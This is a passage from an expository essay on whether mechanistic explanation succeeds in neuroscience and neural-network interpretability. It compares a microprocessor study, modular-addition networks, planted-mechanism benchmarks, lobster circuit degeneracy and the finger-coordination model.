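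They would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find that the music stops without a certain wire, which is the only link to a long extendable rod, and would name the rod the Most Important Component. A rival would find that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object instead. The two would argue until somebody discovered a switch that determines which part the radio needs. (In a real radio, these would presumably be two aerials for different wavebands.)

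The resulting catalogue would help to repair a radio with a burnt part, but not one with several parts out of tune, because those parts would look normal and have normal connections. Lazebnik blames the language biologists use. Their diagrams join proteins with arrows, while an engineer's circuit diagram gives the values needed to calculate what the circuit will do. The essay is a satire, but fifteen years later two researchers carried out a real experiment of this kind.

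### A microprocessor as a test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in early Atari consoles. Another team had dissolved the casings of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how the 6502's 3,510 transistors were connected. This made it possible to simulate the chip accurately enough to run games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They could record or change any transistor at any moment.

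Engineers know how this chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the parts needed to carry it out. To add two numbers, the decoder connects the registers that hold them to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

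The first analysis used the chip's wiring. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections, much as neuroscientists sort cells. One type stored values, two types mostly inverted signals, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groups partly reflect what the transistors do, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show how the chip carries out an instruction. The wiring diagram was still necessary for simulating the chip.

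Next they jammed the transistors in their "on" state, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped every game for 1,560, stopped two games for 200 and stopped only one game for 186. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 perform simple operations that any program might use, so a researcher who concluded that some of them are "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would be wrong.

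Suppose, for example, that jamming a transistor makes the adder lose the carry from the column worth 64. Then 64 + 64 gives 0 instead of 128, but 20 + 30 still gives 50. A game that adds only small numbers before showing its first picture would start normally, but one that adds larger numbers might not start.

To find out what a neuron responds to, neuroscientists often plot a tuning curve, which shows the neuron's firing rate against some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness. However, none of the five they present is directly related to the pixel's brightness, and they suspect that the curves reflect differences between stages of the game.

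They also estimated causal connections between regions of the chip using Granger causality, which tests whether adding one signal's past improves predictions of another signal based on its own past. The analysis correctly found that the decoder influences the registers and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also found communication between two independent parts of the decoder during *Donkey Kong*, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall*. Someone without the chip's design could not have told the true connections from the false ones.

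Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to describe the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six patterns. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but knowing that they exist doesn't explain how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording could identify the patterns only because they had 25 known signals to compare them with, and they chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results.

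### Was it a fair test?

Jonas and Kording think much of the trouble came from the choice of behaviour. Starting a game requires many operations, so a fault in any of them can stop the game from starting. If the chip had repeated a single calculation, damaging transistors would have shown which ones that calculation needs. A better theory would also have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

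One could object that a brain, unlike the chip, is not a general-purpose processor. The chip runs whatever program it is given, and the program for *Donkey Kong* is stored elsewhere, so studying the chip's parts could not reveal a component for that game. Parts of a brain may be more closely tied to particular tasks. Jonas and Kording agree that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip, and that it works in parallel and evolved rather than being designed. But they point out that the chip was easier to study in other ways, because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and they had complete access to it. They also suspect that brain areas are less uniform than they look, since neurons in the same area can respond very differently.

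Another objection is that neuroscientists choose their tasks and hypotheses more carefully than this. For example, researchers silenced one or both sides of the motor cortex in the mice that had to wait before moving, to decide between specific ideas about how the two sides work together. Jonas and Kording accept that they tested only a naive use of the methods, but they doubt that many tasks isolate a single operation, because even simple ones involve attention and several senses. They also think there are too many possible models of the brain for researchers to count on guessing the right one.

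The study is strong evidence that more data alone will not reveal a mechanism, because Jonas and Kording already had perfect data. It is much weaker evidence against experiments designed to test a particular hypothesis, because they ran none.

### A network that adds

Researchers have had more success with a small artificial neural network that adds numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also began to answer nearly all the others correctly.

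They found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding angles. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network first represents each input by the sine and cosine of its angle, *wa* or *wb*. It then combines them using a standard identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives the sine. Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c*:

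cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score is 1 for the correct answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then 0 or 113, and both correspond to a whole number of turns. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

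Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. The network's weights and activations followed regular waves, and a weighted sum of the five predicted scores accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 closely matched a formula built from waves of one frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the network's error by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, and removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

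The explanation also helped them understand how the network learned. They measured how well it performed with only the five frequencies, and found that the mechanism began to form long before performance on new pairs jumped. The jump came as the network lost what it had memorised.

### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add by a different method, which they called the Pizza. They called the method just described the Clock. A Pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

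An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 on a clock. The point halfway between the numbers in each pair lies on the line through 2 and 8. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, whose midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The score therefore has an extra factor that depends on the distance between the inputs:

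|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In one network, they isolated single circles and found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Networks that relied more on attention, which can multiply signals, tended to look like Clocks, while the rest tended to look like Pizzas. But only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles. Many networks may therefore have been doing something else.

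McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the two methods are less different than they seemed. They propose a more general description that covers both. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate that the groups share. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

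In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of networks, as well as the original Clock and Pizza models. In both types, the first layer of neurons after attention receives the sum of a wave for *a* and a wave for *b*, as the Pizza method requires. The researchers conclude that the Clock, as first described, does not occur in practice.

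If they are right, the original explanation was correct about the waves and the final scores but wrong about a step in between. The 2023 checks didn't catch this because they mostly tested whether formulas matched the network's activations and outputs, and more than one way of combining the waves can produce a close match.

Whether a network looks understandable can also depend on the choice of mathematical description. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a messy mixture of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a form of analysis suited to addition. With one suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network can be seen to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*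 (2026) found the addition method, which uses trigonometric identities, in a very different kind of network that gives its answers as images.

### Networks with planted mechanisms

Nobody designed the addition network, so there is no known answer to settle the dispute. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network around a mechanism they have chosen. Tracr, for example, converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one collection of 121 such programs and another of 86, which comes with networks meant to resemble ordinary trained ones more closely. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) presents a way to plant a program in an already trained language model.

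Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten networks with planted mechanisms to test how researchers judge circuits. Researchers usually replace the signals outside a proposed circuit and measure how closely the network's outputs still match the original ones. The closer the match, the higher the circuit's "faithfulness" score. Geng and colleagues altered the known circuits to create many alternatives of the same size. They then compared pairs of these to see whether the circuit with the higher score was also better at reproducing the network's answers to new inputs. They did the same with published circuits for four language-model tasks. The table gives the range, across tasks, of how often the worse circuit had the higher score:

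| Replacement for signals outside the circuit | Ten planted mechanisms | Four language-model tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other inputs | 0.7–16.3% | 4.4–7.8% |
| Average values | 1.1–21.6% | 6.2–24.7% |
| Zeros | 8.4–70.2% | 18.6–53.4% |

On one planted task, Geng and colleagues compared the known mechanism with altered versions of it. The worse circuit scored higher in 1.1% of comparisons when they used values from other inputs, and in 71.7% when they used zeros. With zeros, the circuits that wrongly scored higher reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the network's answers. The test of new inputs also used values from other inputs, which may partly explain why that method did best. Errors also occurred with circuits that had not been altered on purpose. When they used values from other inputs to compare circuits that four automatic search methods had found in language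 models, the worse circuit scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs.

Other tests plant features instead of whole circuits. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Three types of autoencoder accounted for 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found in its own tests that autoencoders generally recover all the features only if each is extremely rare.

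In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial data more realistic by including features that tend to occur together or form hierarchies. They found that an autoencoder can reconstruct the data well without finding the true features. Their data consist of features added together, as the method assumes, so an autoencoder that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real language model, where that assumption may be false.

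Some attempts to recover whole programs have gone better. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as programs and searched for a short part that was enough to do the task. They often found a simple program when the network could handle longer inputs than it was trained on. These networks had learned their tasks without a planted program, which suggests that ordinary training can produce short programs.

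These results are hard to compare because researchers have no generally accepted benchmark. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends more tests on systems with known mechanisms, but leaves open whether every explanation of a network can be checked against an objectively correct answer.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

Size and access do not explain why the addition network was easier to understand than the chip. Researchers could read and change everything in both, and the network has more than 200,000 weights, compared with the chip's 3,510 transistors.

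A more important difference is that the network only does addition. Nanda and colleagues could run it on every possible input, and any part that affected the output had to be involved in addition. The chip performed many operations during each game, and Jonas and Kording had no way to separate them.

Mathematicians already knew several ways to add on a circle, which also helped. Researchers who saw waves in the weights could guess how the network used them and derive exact predictions. The multiplication networks seemed impossible to interpret until someone looked for the right kind of wave. Jonas and Kording deliberately worked without such guidance, although engineers could have told them to look for an adder.

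The addition network's structure was simple once researchers had the right description, since five frequencies accounted for nearly all of its computation. Autoencoders likewise work best when only a few features are active at a time. When many are active together, different combinations of features can fit the same activations almost equally well.

Finally, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the operations they thought those parts performed, and the network still worked. This test is much harder to pass than a test of whether a part's activity correlates with something, as the chip's supposedly brightness-tuned transistors show. But it didn't settle how the waves are combined, which was later disputed.

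The addition network had all these advantages at once, so its success doesn't show which of them matter most. One way to find out would be to repeat the chip study with a program that only adds numbers. Jonas and Kording mention running simpler programs of this kind as possible future work.

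## Does the evidence single out one mechanism?

The first explanation of the addition network passed the checks that Nanda and colleagues ran, but later researchers concluded that one of its steps was wrong. An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the standards of proof rule out every other candidate. Moore's theorem shows that observing behaviour alone can't rule them all out, and measuring and changing the parts may not either.

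### Twenty million versions of a rhythm

In lobsters and crabs, a small group of nerve cells drives muscles in the stomach by firing in a fixed order. The pacemaker cells fire a burst of pulses, which inhibits the other cells. When the inhibition ends, the other cells rebound with their own bursts, first a cell called LP and then cells of a type called PY.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with one model cell for the pacemakers, one for LP and one for PY, and seven inhibitory synapses between them. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in how readily their membranes let various ions through. Four of the synapses could have five strengths and the other three could have six, ranging from no connection to one that holds the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. The number of combinations is:

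5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

They simulated every combination and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters:

| Requirement | Versions that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measurements of the rhythm within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 successful versions include all 150 combinations of cells, and across them six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, had one of its three weakest settings in 99.9% of the versions, and it is also weak in real animals. Even among 633 versions that matched a chosen one to within 10% on all 15 measurements, most synapses covered the whole range.

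Biologists call this degeneracy, the ability of different structures to perform the same function. The settings still matter, since almost 98% of the versions failed. Whether a given synapse strength works depends on the rest of the circuit. The same synapses could produce a lobster-like rhythm with one set of cells and an abnormal rhythm with another. The successful versions all have the same three kinds of cell firing in the same order, but they can differ in organisation as well as in synapse strength, because some lack a synapse altogether.

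Simulations show that such variety is possible, but not that it occurs in animals. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned in *Models wagging the dog* whether a database of models is suited to determining how real circuits are built. Measurements have since supported the main idea. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many quantities important to the circuit differ two- to sixfold between animals. In *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, Goaillard (2009) found that the timing of the bursts within each cycle is nevertheless consistent from crab to crab. Even the most variable event, the start of the PY burst, had a standard deviation of only 5% of a cycle.

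Some quantities vary much less than others. In *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022), Anwar, Martinez and colleagues applied artificial synaptic signals to the LP cell of crabs. The features of the signal that most influenced the cell's timing varied least between animals.

Hidden differences between animals can appear when conditions change. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* describes experiments in which every crab had a regular rhythm at low temperatures, but heating made the rhythms irregular in a different way in each animal. The circuits had fallen silent by 31 °C in 2006 and 2016, but were still working well at that temperature in 2012 and 2021, when the ocean had been warmer. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* reports a similar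 effect of injury, which impaired behaviour more in some animals than in others because their synapses differed.

### Every explanation of one small network

A biologist can deal with degeneracy by measuring the particular crab being studied. But Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that even when they knew every weight in an artificial network, that single network could have thousands of explanations that met the usual standards.

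Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. One is to first find a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections, and then interpret it. The circuit must give the same answers as the whole network even with everything else removed. Researchers then assign each neuron an operation, which in these tests was a logic gate such as AND or OR. The interpretation must be consistent, meaning that translating a neuron's inputs into "on" and "off" and applying its gate gives the same result as running the network and translating the neuron's output.

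The other way is to propose an algorithm first and then locate it in the network. Researchers run the network on one input and record the activations of the neurons that supposedly carry out some step. They run it again on a second input while holding those neurons at the recorded values, and they make the matching change in the algorithm. The localization is perfect if the network and the algorithm then give the same output for every pair of inputs.

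Méloux and colleagues applied both methods to a network that computes exclusive-or, which is "on" when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to list the candidates. They found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. These had about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried two, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places in the network.

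In another network of the same size, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. They also listed all 56 logical formulas for exclusive-or that were short enough for the network to carry out. Four of these fitted, each in at least two places.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid localization, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

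Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Networks built for practical tasks may have less spare capacity, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

### Different circuits for the same computation

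In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each input consisted of five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model's task was to copy the sixth word next.

Four versions of the task each used words from a single frequency band, ranging from rarer words to very common ones, and a fifth version mixed the bands. For each of five models and each version, the researchers drew three samples of words and searched for a circuit in each, which gave 75 circuits. The search starts with all of a model's connections and tests them one at a time, replacing each connection's signal with the signal from an input that lacks the repetition. If the model's output hardly changes, the search drops that connection.

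Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search, not from the frequency of the words. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared only 39% of the connections found in either circuit, and two from different bands shared 37%. The circuits still showed some signs of specialisation. Overlap was slightly higher within bands than between them in all five models, and the circuits for rarer words were bigger in the four larger models.

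Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences did by adding the connections specific to one band to those found in all five versions of the task. In the largest model, this improved accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others. Connections specialised for that band should have helped much less on the others.

The connections that appeared in at least three of the five versions formed a shared core. In the four larger models, this core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the connections found in all five versions and the full circuits. The connections found in all five included most of a known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some attention heads record which word came before each word, and later heads use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

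A method that never detects specialisation would have produced the same result, so they built a control task with two known routes to an answer. In this task, a cue indicated whether small transformers should copy from the input or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six of the trained networks, ablations had confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components, and the search found this division in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked equally well on one another's inputs. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

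The copying result covers only one family of models and one kind of variation, although a smaller study of subject–verb agreement found broadly the same pattern. The circuits consist of connections between whole components, so the study could have missed specialisation inside a component or at particular positions in the text. The added connections did help their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers used zeros as replacement signals, but zeros left the larger models barely able to do the task, so the disappearance is only weak evidence against the advantage.

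Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the search is unstable and that different circuits can do the same job. These findings don't show that the models themselves normally use several independent routes. Both could be true of a model with one redundant mechanism if the search kept a different selection of its connections each time.

### The argument for scepticism

Such results invite a general argument:

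1. A mechanistic explanation is correct only if the components, operations and organisation it describes are the ones that produce the phenomenon.
2. Several explanations of the same phenomenon in the same system can meet all the standards that researchers apply.
3. These explanations contradict one another, so at most one of them is correct.
4. Therefore, meeting the standards does not show that an explanation is correct.

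The conclusion follows from the premises. The exclusive-or networks are the best evidence for the second premise, because an exhaustive search found the rivals. The lobster simulations do not support it, since each simulated circuit has its own definite settings. The copying study supports it only in part, because its circuits differ in which connections they include but don't amount to conflicting accounts of how the models copy.

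The conclusion also applies only to the standards in use, not to every possible test. To conclude that nobody could ever identify a mechanism, a sceptic would also have to show that no feasible experiment would separate the remaining candidates. None of these studies shows that, although Méloux and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the necessary computations may set a limit.

### Do the rivals really disagree?

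One reply rejects the third premise. If rival explanations agree at a coarser level of description, researchers can accept what they have in common. Two of the four formulas that fitted the second exclusive-or network are:

(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)

not ((*A* and *B*) or not (*A* or *B*))

The first two formulas are equivalent by an elementary rule of logic, and they fit the same neurons. The first treats a neuron as detecting that at least one input is on, while the second treats the same neuron as detecting that neither is, which is a difference in labelling. The other two formulas also rely on whether any input is on and whether both are, with some repetition. All four therefore fit a single description, in which the network makes these two distinctions and combines them. McCracken and colleagues proposed a similar reconciliation of the Clock and Pizza methods of modular addition.

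This reply can be taken too far, because a sufficiently vague description will always fit. That the network computes exclusive-or is true on every candidate explanation, but it is the phenomenon to be explained. To count as an explanation, the coarser description still has to specify what would happen if someone changed a part. The reply also can't reconcile candidates that predict different results from such changes, as some do.

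### Are prediction and control enough?

Another reply is to drop the first premise and require only that an explanation be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method that locates an algorithm's variables in a network. Critics argued that its interventions might work by activating normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation could misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders answered, in part, that the explanation still let people predict and control the network.

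That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model under familiar conditions, but it is less satisfactory when conditions change. An account of a crab's circuit with the wrong synaptic strengths could correctly predict the circuit's rhythm in cool water and still fail to predict how it breaks down in warm water. People often want a mechanism because they need to know what will happen in circumstances they haven't yet observed, and then they still have to choose between the candidates.

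### Adding independent standards

The most promising reply is that researchers can apply more standards. One of the 59 circuits in the second exclusive-or network has 24 interpretations, and four of these agree about every neuron except the output. In all four, a neuron *P* is on when the two inputs are the same, and a neuron *Q* is on when they differ. They disagree about how the output neuron uses *P* and *Q*:

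| *P* | *Q* | Copy *Q* | Reverse *P* | *Q* or not *P* | *Q* and not *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | off | off | off | off |
| off | on | on | on | on | on |
| on | on | on | off | on | off |
| off | off | off | on | on | off |

When the network runs normally, only the first two rows occur, and all four interpretations give the same output. An experimenter could tell them apart with two interventions, forcing *P* and *Q* both on and then both off, because each interpretation predicts a different pair of results. If the output fell between on and off, none of the four would be adequate. All four meet the consistency standard only because it doesn't require this test.

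Some additional standards help more than others. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They see more promise in requiring researchers to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving components out. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend searching at least three times, testing each circuit under every condition, and keeping only the connections that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any selected component. In the copying task, this practice raised the apparent accuracy of the universal connections by 22 to 85 percentage points.

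It matters that the standards have different weaknesses. Yavuz's neurons passed several checks that set activations to zero, but failed when the activations were replaced with values from other questions. Méloux and colleagues did not count how many of their candidates would survive a combination of tests, so we don't know how much of the problem would remain.

When several candidates survive, researchers can report all of them. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* estimates the whole range of combinations of 31 quantities that would produce the rhythm observed in the crab's circuit. A claim that holds for every surviving candidate is well supported even if the candidates differ in other ways. In the lobster simulations, for example, the strengths of most synapses remain undetermined, but the synapse from LP to PY almost certainly has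 to be weak.

### The unit of explanation as a hypothesis

The search for what the candidates share also plays a part in the method that Hu and colleagues propose. They set out five principles:

- Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons, as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish the information a system contains from the information it uses.
- Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
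- Distinguish knowing what each part does from knowing how the parts depend on one another.
- Ask what stays constant across conditions, and then reconsider the choice of unit.

Researchers should also ask at every stage how far a result depends on the way they measured it.

According to Hu and colleagues, researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organised at whatever scale their method gave good results. But in the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode features of a task after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to those features. Studying only the selective neurons would have missed this. In other cases single neurons are the right unit, and changing them changes behaviour in the expected way.

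Hu and colleagues suggest finding out which case applies by varying the conditions and checking which description still holds. When researchers train several sparse autoencoders on the same model, individual features often differ from one run to the next, while the larger subspaces they occupy stay the same, so the subspaces are a better unit. By the same reasoning, the shared core is a better unit than a single connection for explaining how the Pythia models (the family in the copying study) copy words.

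This is a sensible procedure, but a constant result can still be misleading. A method with a built-in bias will produce the same error every time, and a component may appear in every circuit because all language tasks need it, whatever its role in the one under study. Hu and colleagues argue from past cases and do not test whether people who follow the principles reach better explanations. Researchers may also want to explain the features that vary. The order of the bursts is the same in every healthy crab, but a biologist needs to know a particular crab's synaptic strengths and membrane properties to explain why its rhythm fails in a particular way when the water warms.

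## What if a system does not come apart into separate components?

Anyone looking for the right unit of explanation assumes that the system has separable parts of some kind. The philosophers Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero think this assumption is sometimes false. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013), they argue that neuroscience already uses a real alternative to mechanistic explanation, in reply to several mechanists who had claimed that biology has none.

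They define an explanation as mechanistic if it divides a system into components (decomposition) and assigns an operation to each (localization). They claim that some explanations in systems neuroscience, the study of how large groups of nerve cells work together, do neither, unless one interprets "decomposition" and "localization" so loosely that they become trivial. So mechanists must either broaden their account to include these explanations or admit that it has counterexamples.

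Their examples come from models that treat the brain as a network of nodes and connections. Two measures describe such a network: clustering, which is how often two neighbours of a node are also connected to each other, and average path length, which is the average number of steps between two nodes by the shortest route. In a ring of a thousand nodes, each connected to its ten nearest neighbours, the clustering is high, at 0.67, but the average path is about 50 steps long. If someone replaces 1% of the connections with random ones, the clustering hardly changes, but the average path shrinks to a small fraction of that length because the new connections act as shortcuts. Researchers call a network with high clustering and short paths a small-world network, and they have found similar organisation in brains.

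The short paths are a property of the whole network. No single node produces them, and many other sets of shortcuts would work equally well. According to Burnston's *Getting over Atomism*, Silberstein and Chemero think that such models, combined with equations for how activity changes over time, explain cognitive capacities as well as schizophrenia and autism, which they treat as disorders of connectivity. They accept that brains have parts and that decomposition explains some of what brains do.

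### Is the definition too strict?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists have widely adopted a minimal definition of mechanism that doesn't require the parts to be modular, or even clearly localized or separate in space.

In the follow-up chapter *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, Silberstein replies that this makes the account nearly empty. Mechanistic explanation differed from other causal explanation because it explained a whole by the parts that compose it. If mechanists give that up, Silberstein argues, they are only describing scientific method in general.

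Burnston keeps decomposition but rejects atomism, a strict version of it in which each part has a function that investigators can specify with little reference to the rest of the system. He agrees that complex systems refute atomism. The brain area MT, for example, is known for responding to visual motion, but it also responds to depth, and electrically stimulating it can affect an animal's judgements of depth. About 94% of its cells are selective for both, so neuroscientists can't divide it into a motion part and a depth part.

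Researchers can still find out what MT does in a given context and how this differs from what other areas do. Burnston thinks that is enough for decomposition. Even a single cell can have several functions if the timing of its pulses matters. Suppose a cell fires equally often for light and dark, but at the peaks of a background rhythm for dark and at the troughs for light. The timing of its pulses then distinguishes light from dark.

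This defence would be useless if every experiment counted as a new context. Burnston therefore recommends finding out which changes of context alter a part's function. For example, the description of MT as representing depth applies to both moving and stationary scenes. Burnston claims only that complexity by itself doesn't show that a system can't be decomposed in this way, not that every system can be.

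That seems right, and it means the question has to be settled case by case. Silberstein claims in a talk abstract, reproduced in The Brains Blog's *Michael Silberstein Webinar on Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (2019), that decomposition sometimes fails in principle. Failure in principle is hard to establish, because a failed attempt may only mean that investigators chose the wrong parts or contexts.

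### Two moving fingers

The most discussed case in this dispute concerns a simple movement. People move their two index fingers in alternation, bending one while they straighten the other, and gradually speed up. At a critical rate they switch, without meaning to, to bending both at once. They do not switch back when they slow down, and people who begin by moving both fingers together don't switch at all. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, describe this experiment, which Kelso introduced, and the equation that Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz published for it in 1985:

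d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*

Here *φ* is the phase difference, or how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when the fingers move together and π, or half a cycle, when they alternate. Both *a* and *b* are positive, and *b*/*a* falls as the movement speeds up.

The right-hand side is zero at both *φ* = 0 and *φ* = π, so either pattern would continue if nothing disturbed it. To find out whether alternation survives a small disturbance *δ*, let *φ* = π + *δ*. Then sin *φ* is approximately −*δ* and sin 2*φ* is approximately 2*δ*, which gives:

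d*δ*/d*t* ≈ (*a* − 4*b*)*δ*

The factor in brackets is negative when *b*/*a* is above 0.25, so the disturbance dies away. Below 0.25 it is positive, and even a tiny disturbance grows until the fingers are moving together. Near *φ* = 0 the same steps give −(*a* + 4*b*)*δ*, so moving together is always stable.

While both patterns are stable, a tipping point lies between them, where cos *φ* = −*a*/(4*b*). Alternation recovers only from disturbances that fall short of this point. With *a* set to 1:

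| *b*/*a* | Time for a small disturbance of alternation to halve | Limit of recoverable disturbance | Time to halve when moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 71° | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 60° | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 3.5 | 34° | 0.32 |
| 0.26 | 17.3 | 16° | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | Never (it doubles in 3.5) | None | 0.39 |

The equation therefore also predicts that, as people approach the critical rate, they will recover more slowly from a nudge and random variations in their timing will increase. If a program simply changed patterns at a set speed, like an automatic gearbox, there would be no reason to expect either effect. Kelso and colleagues found both in experiments soon afterwards. Extended versions of the model also describe coordination between an arm and a leg, and between two people who watch each other move.

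### Does the equation explain the switch?

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, use the finger model to illustrate a mapping requirement. Under this requirement, a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisation of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components. Otherwise, the model only describes the phenomenon. The mapping can be partial. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes Kaplan as requiring only that at least one variable match a component and at least one dependency between variables match a causal relation.

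The finger model seems to fail even this lenient test. The phase difference is a feature of the behaviour to be explained, and nothing in the equation represents a muscle, nerve or brain region.

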